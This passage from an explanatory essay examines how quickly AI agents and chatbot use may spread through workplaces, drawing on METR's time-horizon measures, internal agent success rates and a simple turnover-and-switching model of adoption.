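Critics of the slow forecast think the comparison with electricity overlooks how AI differs from earlier technologies. *Lab vs. Life* describes the argument that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas companies had to restructure jobs to suit those technologies. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable agent could read a company's manuals, use its existing software and answer emails as a human colleague would.

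In that case nobody would need to learn a new habit. A manager who already sends invoices to a colleague for checking could send them to an agent instead. Most of the learning that limits Narayanan and Kapoor's third stage would disappear, as would some of the fourth stage, because the office could keep working as before.

This would also make surveys of workers a poor guide to how far AI has spread. If four of the ten people who process insurance claims in an office leave, and the company gives their claims to AI agents instead of hiring replacements, AI would handle 40% of the claims. But if none of the remaining six uses AI, a survey of the staff would find no AI use. An agent isn't a stayer, a leaver or an entrant, so applying the accounting identity to workers would miss the whole change. Researchers would need to apply it to claims or hours of work instead.

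The argument depends on agents being good enough to fit into an ordinary workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, so an agent can't just read it. New employees learn it over months by asking colleagues and making mistakes. An agent would need to learn it in a similar way, or someone would have to write it down, which is itself a kind of reorganisation.

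### What agents could do by late 2026

The best-known measure of agents' ability is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are still improving fast but are getting harder to measure.

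AI use at work has grown much more slowly than the time horizon of AI agents, the length of tasks they can complete. The share of American workers using AI rose from 41% to 45% in six months, while a horizon doubling every four months would have nearly tripled. Better agents evidently don't bring in new users in proportion. A sudden change is still possible, because an agent may need a person to run it until it can do all of a job rather than nine tenths of it.

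METR itself warns against treating the horizon as a measure of how many jobs AI can do, for three reasons. The human times reflect how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a recent hire, rather than an experienced employee. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

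Agents do much worse when a task calls for judgment. Newsroom America describes an experiment in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed at 75% of tasks in one difficult kind of programming. The 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, therefore seems to be a few hours at most for real research at OpenAI.

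Such internal figures are far lower than METR's trend would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the two using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's trend gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9.

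Naam's largest ratios compare the newest models in the extrapolation with whichever models the companies had measured. When he compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Real work may also include tasks that no one could complete as described, which would make agents look worse than they are. Even so, a difference of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore in a forecast about ordinary offices.

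Reliability matters because someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, an agent succeeds with probability p, checking the result takes c minutes, and the person redoes the task after a failure. Then

expected human time = c + (1 − p) × T

so the agent saves time only if c is less than p × T. For a two-hour task and a 46% success rate, checking has to take less than 55 minutes. Someone who can check the result in 20 minutes saves about 35 minutes per task, while someone who needs an hour loses about five. With a success rate of 80%, the same two people save 76 and 36 minutes.

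Users' skill therefore matters a great deal while agents often fail, and matters less as agents become reliable. The critics' argument is about agents that people can trust without much checking, but at the success rates inside OpenAI in late 2026, people still had to learn when to trust an agent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within a year the company's researchers came to use coding agents throughout the day, often running several at once, while people continued to set research priorities and judge results. This shows that skilled employees can substantially change how they work in a short time. But these researchers are among the world's most expert users, and their employer had a strong incentive to help them.

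Some forecasters think AI research will now accelerate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI may already have doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence would greatly speed up invention, but hospitals and courts would still have to decide what to do with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI could overcome such obstacles, though they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

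### A simple projection

We can get a rough idea of what these positions imply by assuming that non-users disappear at a constant rate. Let s be the switching rate and m the turnover rate, which is 1/43 a year for a workforce with 43-year careers, and suppose that all new workers use AI. If N is the share of workers who don't use it, then

N after t years = N at the start × e^(−(s + m)t)

time needed = ln(N at the start / N at the end) / (s + m)

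When use rises from 40% to 80%, the share of non-users falls from 60% to 20%, and ln(60/20) is about 1.1. The table also shows how long it takes when use starts at 5%.

| Switching rate | From 40% to 80% | From 5% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 a year | 6 years | 9 years |
| 0.03 a year | 21 years | 29 years |
| Zero | 47 years | 67 years |

The first row could describe first use at work. In the American tracker, non-users fell from 59.3% of workers to 54.8% in half a year, a combined rate of about 0.16 a year, or 0.13 from switching alone. If the combined rate continued, 80% of workers would use AI by late 2032. The estimate is rough, because a fall one percentage point larger or smaller in that half-year would move the date by between one and two years.

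A rate of 0.03 might describe heavy reliance on AI if most people settle into a few uses and change slowly after that, as Bing Copilot's users seemed to. The last row would apply to jobs that existing workers can't learn, so employers have to wait for people trained to do them. Here 5% is probably the better starting point, since few workplaces have reorganised around AI.

But the formula exaggerates how long turnover takes because it treats everyone as equally likely to leave in any year, so 37% of today's workers would still be at work after 43 years. If everyone instead retires after exactly 43 years and non-users are spread evenly across ages, raising use from 40% to 80% takes 29 years rather than 47. If the non-users are all the oldest workers, it takes 17 years.

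Work use of chatbots in 2026 is closer to the even case. With the rates for each age group in Pew Research Center's survey, and workers' ages spread evenly from 22 to 65, use would reach 80% after about 28 years. The age gap barely shortens that time, because more than half of workers under 50 don't use chatbots at work either, and many of them won't retire for decades.

Assuming that all new workers use AI may overstate how fast turnover spreads its use. If only 41% of new workers use it, the same share as among workers under 30 in 2026, and nobody later starts or stops, overall use can never rise above 41%.

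AI may also be useless in some jobs. If 10% of workers have such jobs, at most 90% of workers will use AI, and reaching 80% at a switching rate of 0.15 takes about nine years instead of six. If 25% of workers have such jobs, use never reaches 80%.

The switching rate is unlikely to be the same for everyone, and older Americans have taken up ChatGPT more slowly than younger ones. Suppose half of the non-users switch at 0.25 a year and the other half at 0.05. The average rate is still 0.15 at first, but it falls as the faster group switches, so reaching 80% takes eight years. The rate could also rise, as it did among Iowa's farmers, if people are waiting to see how AI works out for their colleagues.

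If employers hand work to agents directly, the speed of AI's spread depends on how quickly they convert their operations, not on workers' willingness to switch. Conversion could be very fast, but it doesn't have to be. AT&T never had to persuade its subscribers to dial, yet at the pace of its conversions in the 1930s, going from 40% to 80% dial service would have taken about 21 years.
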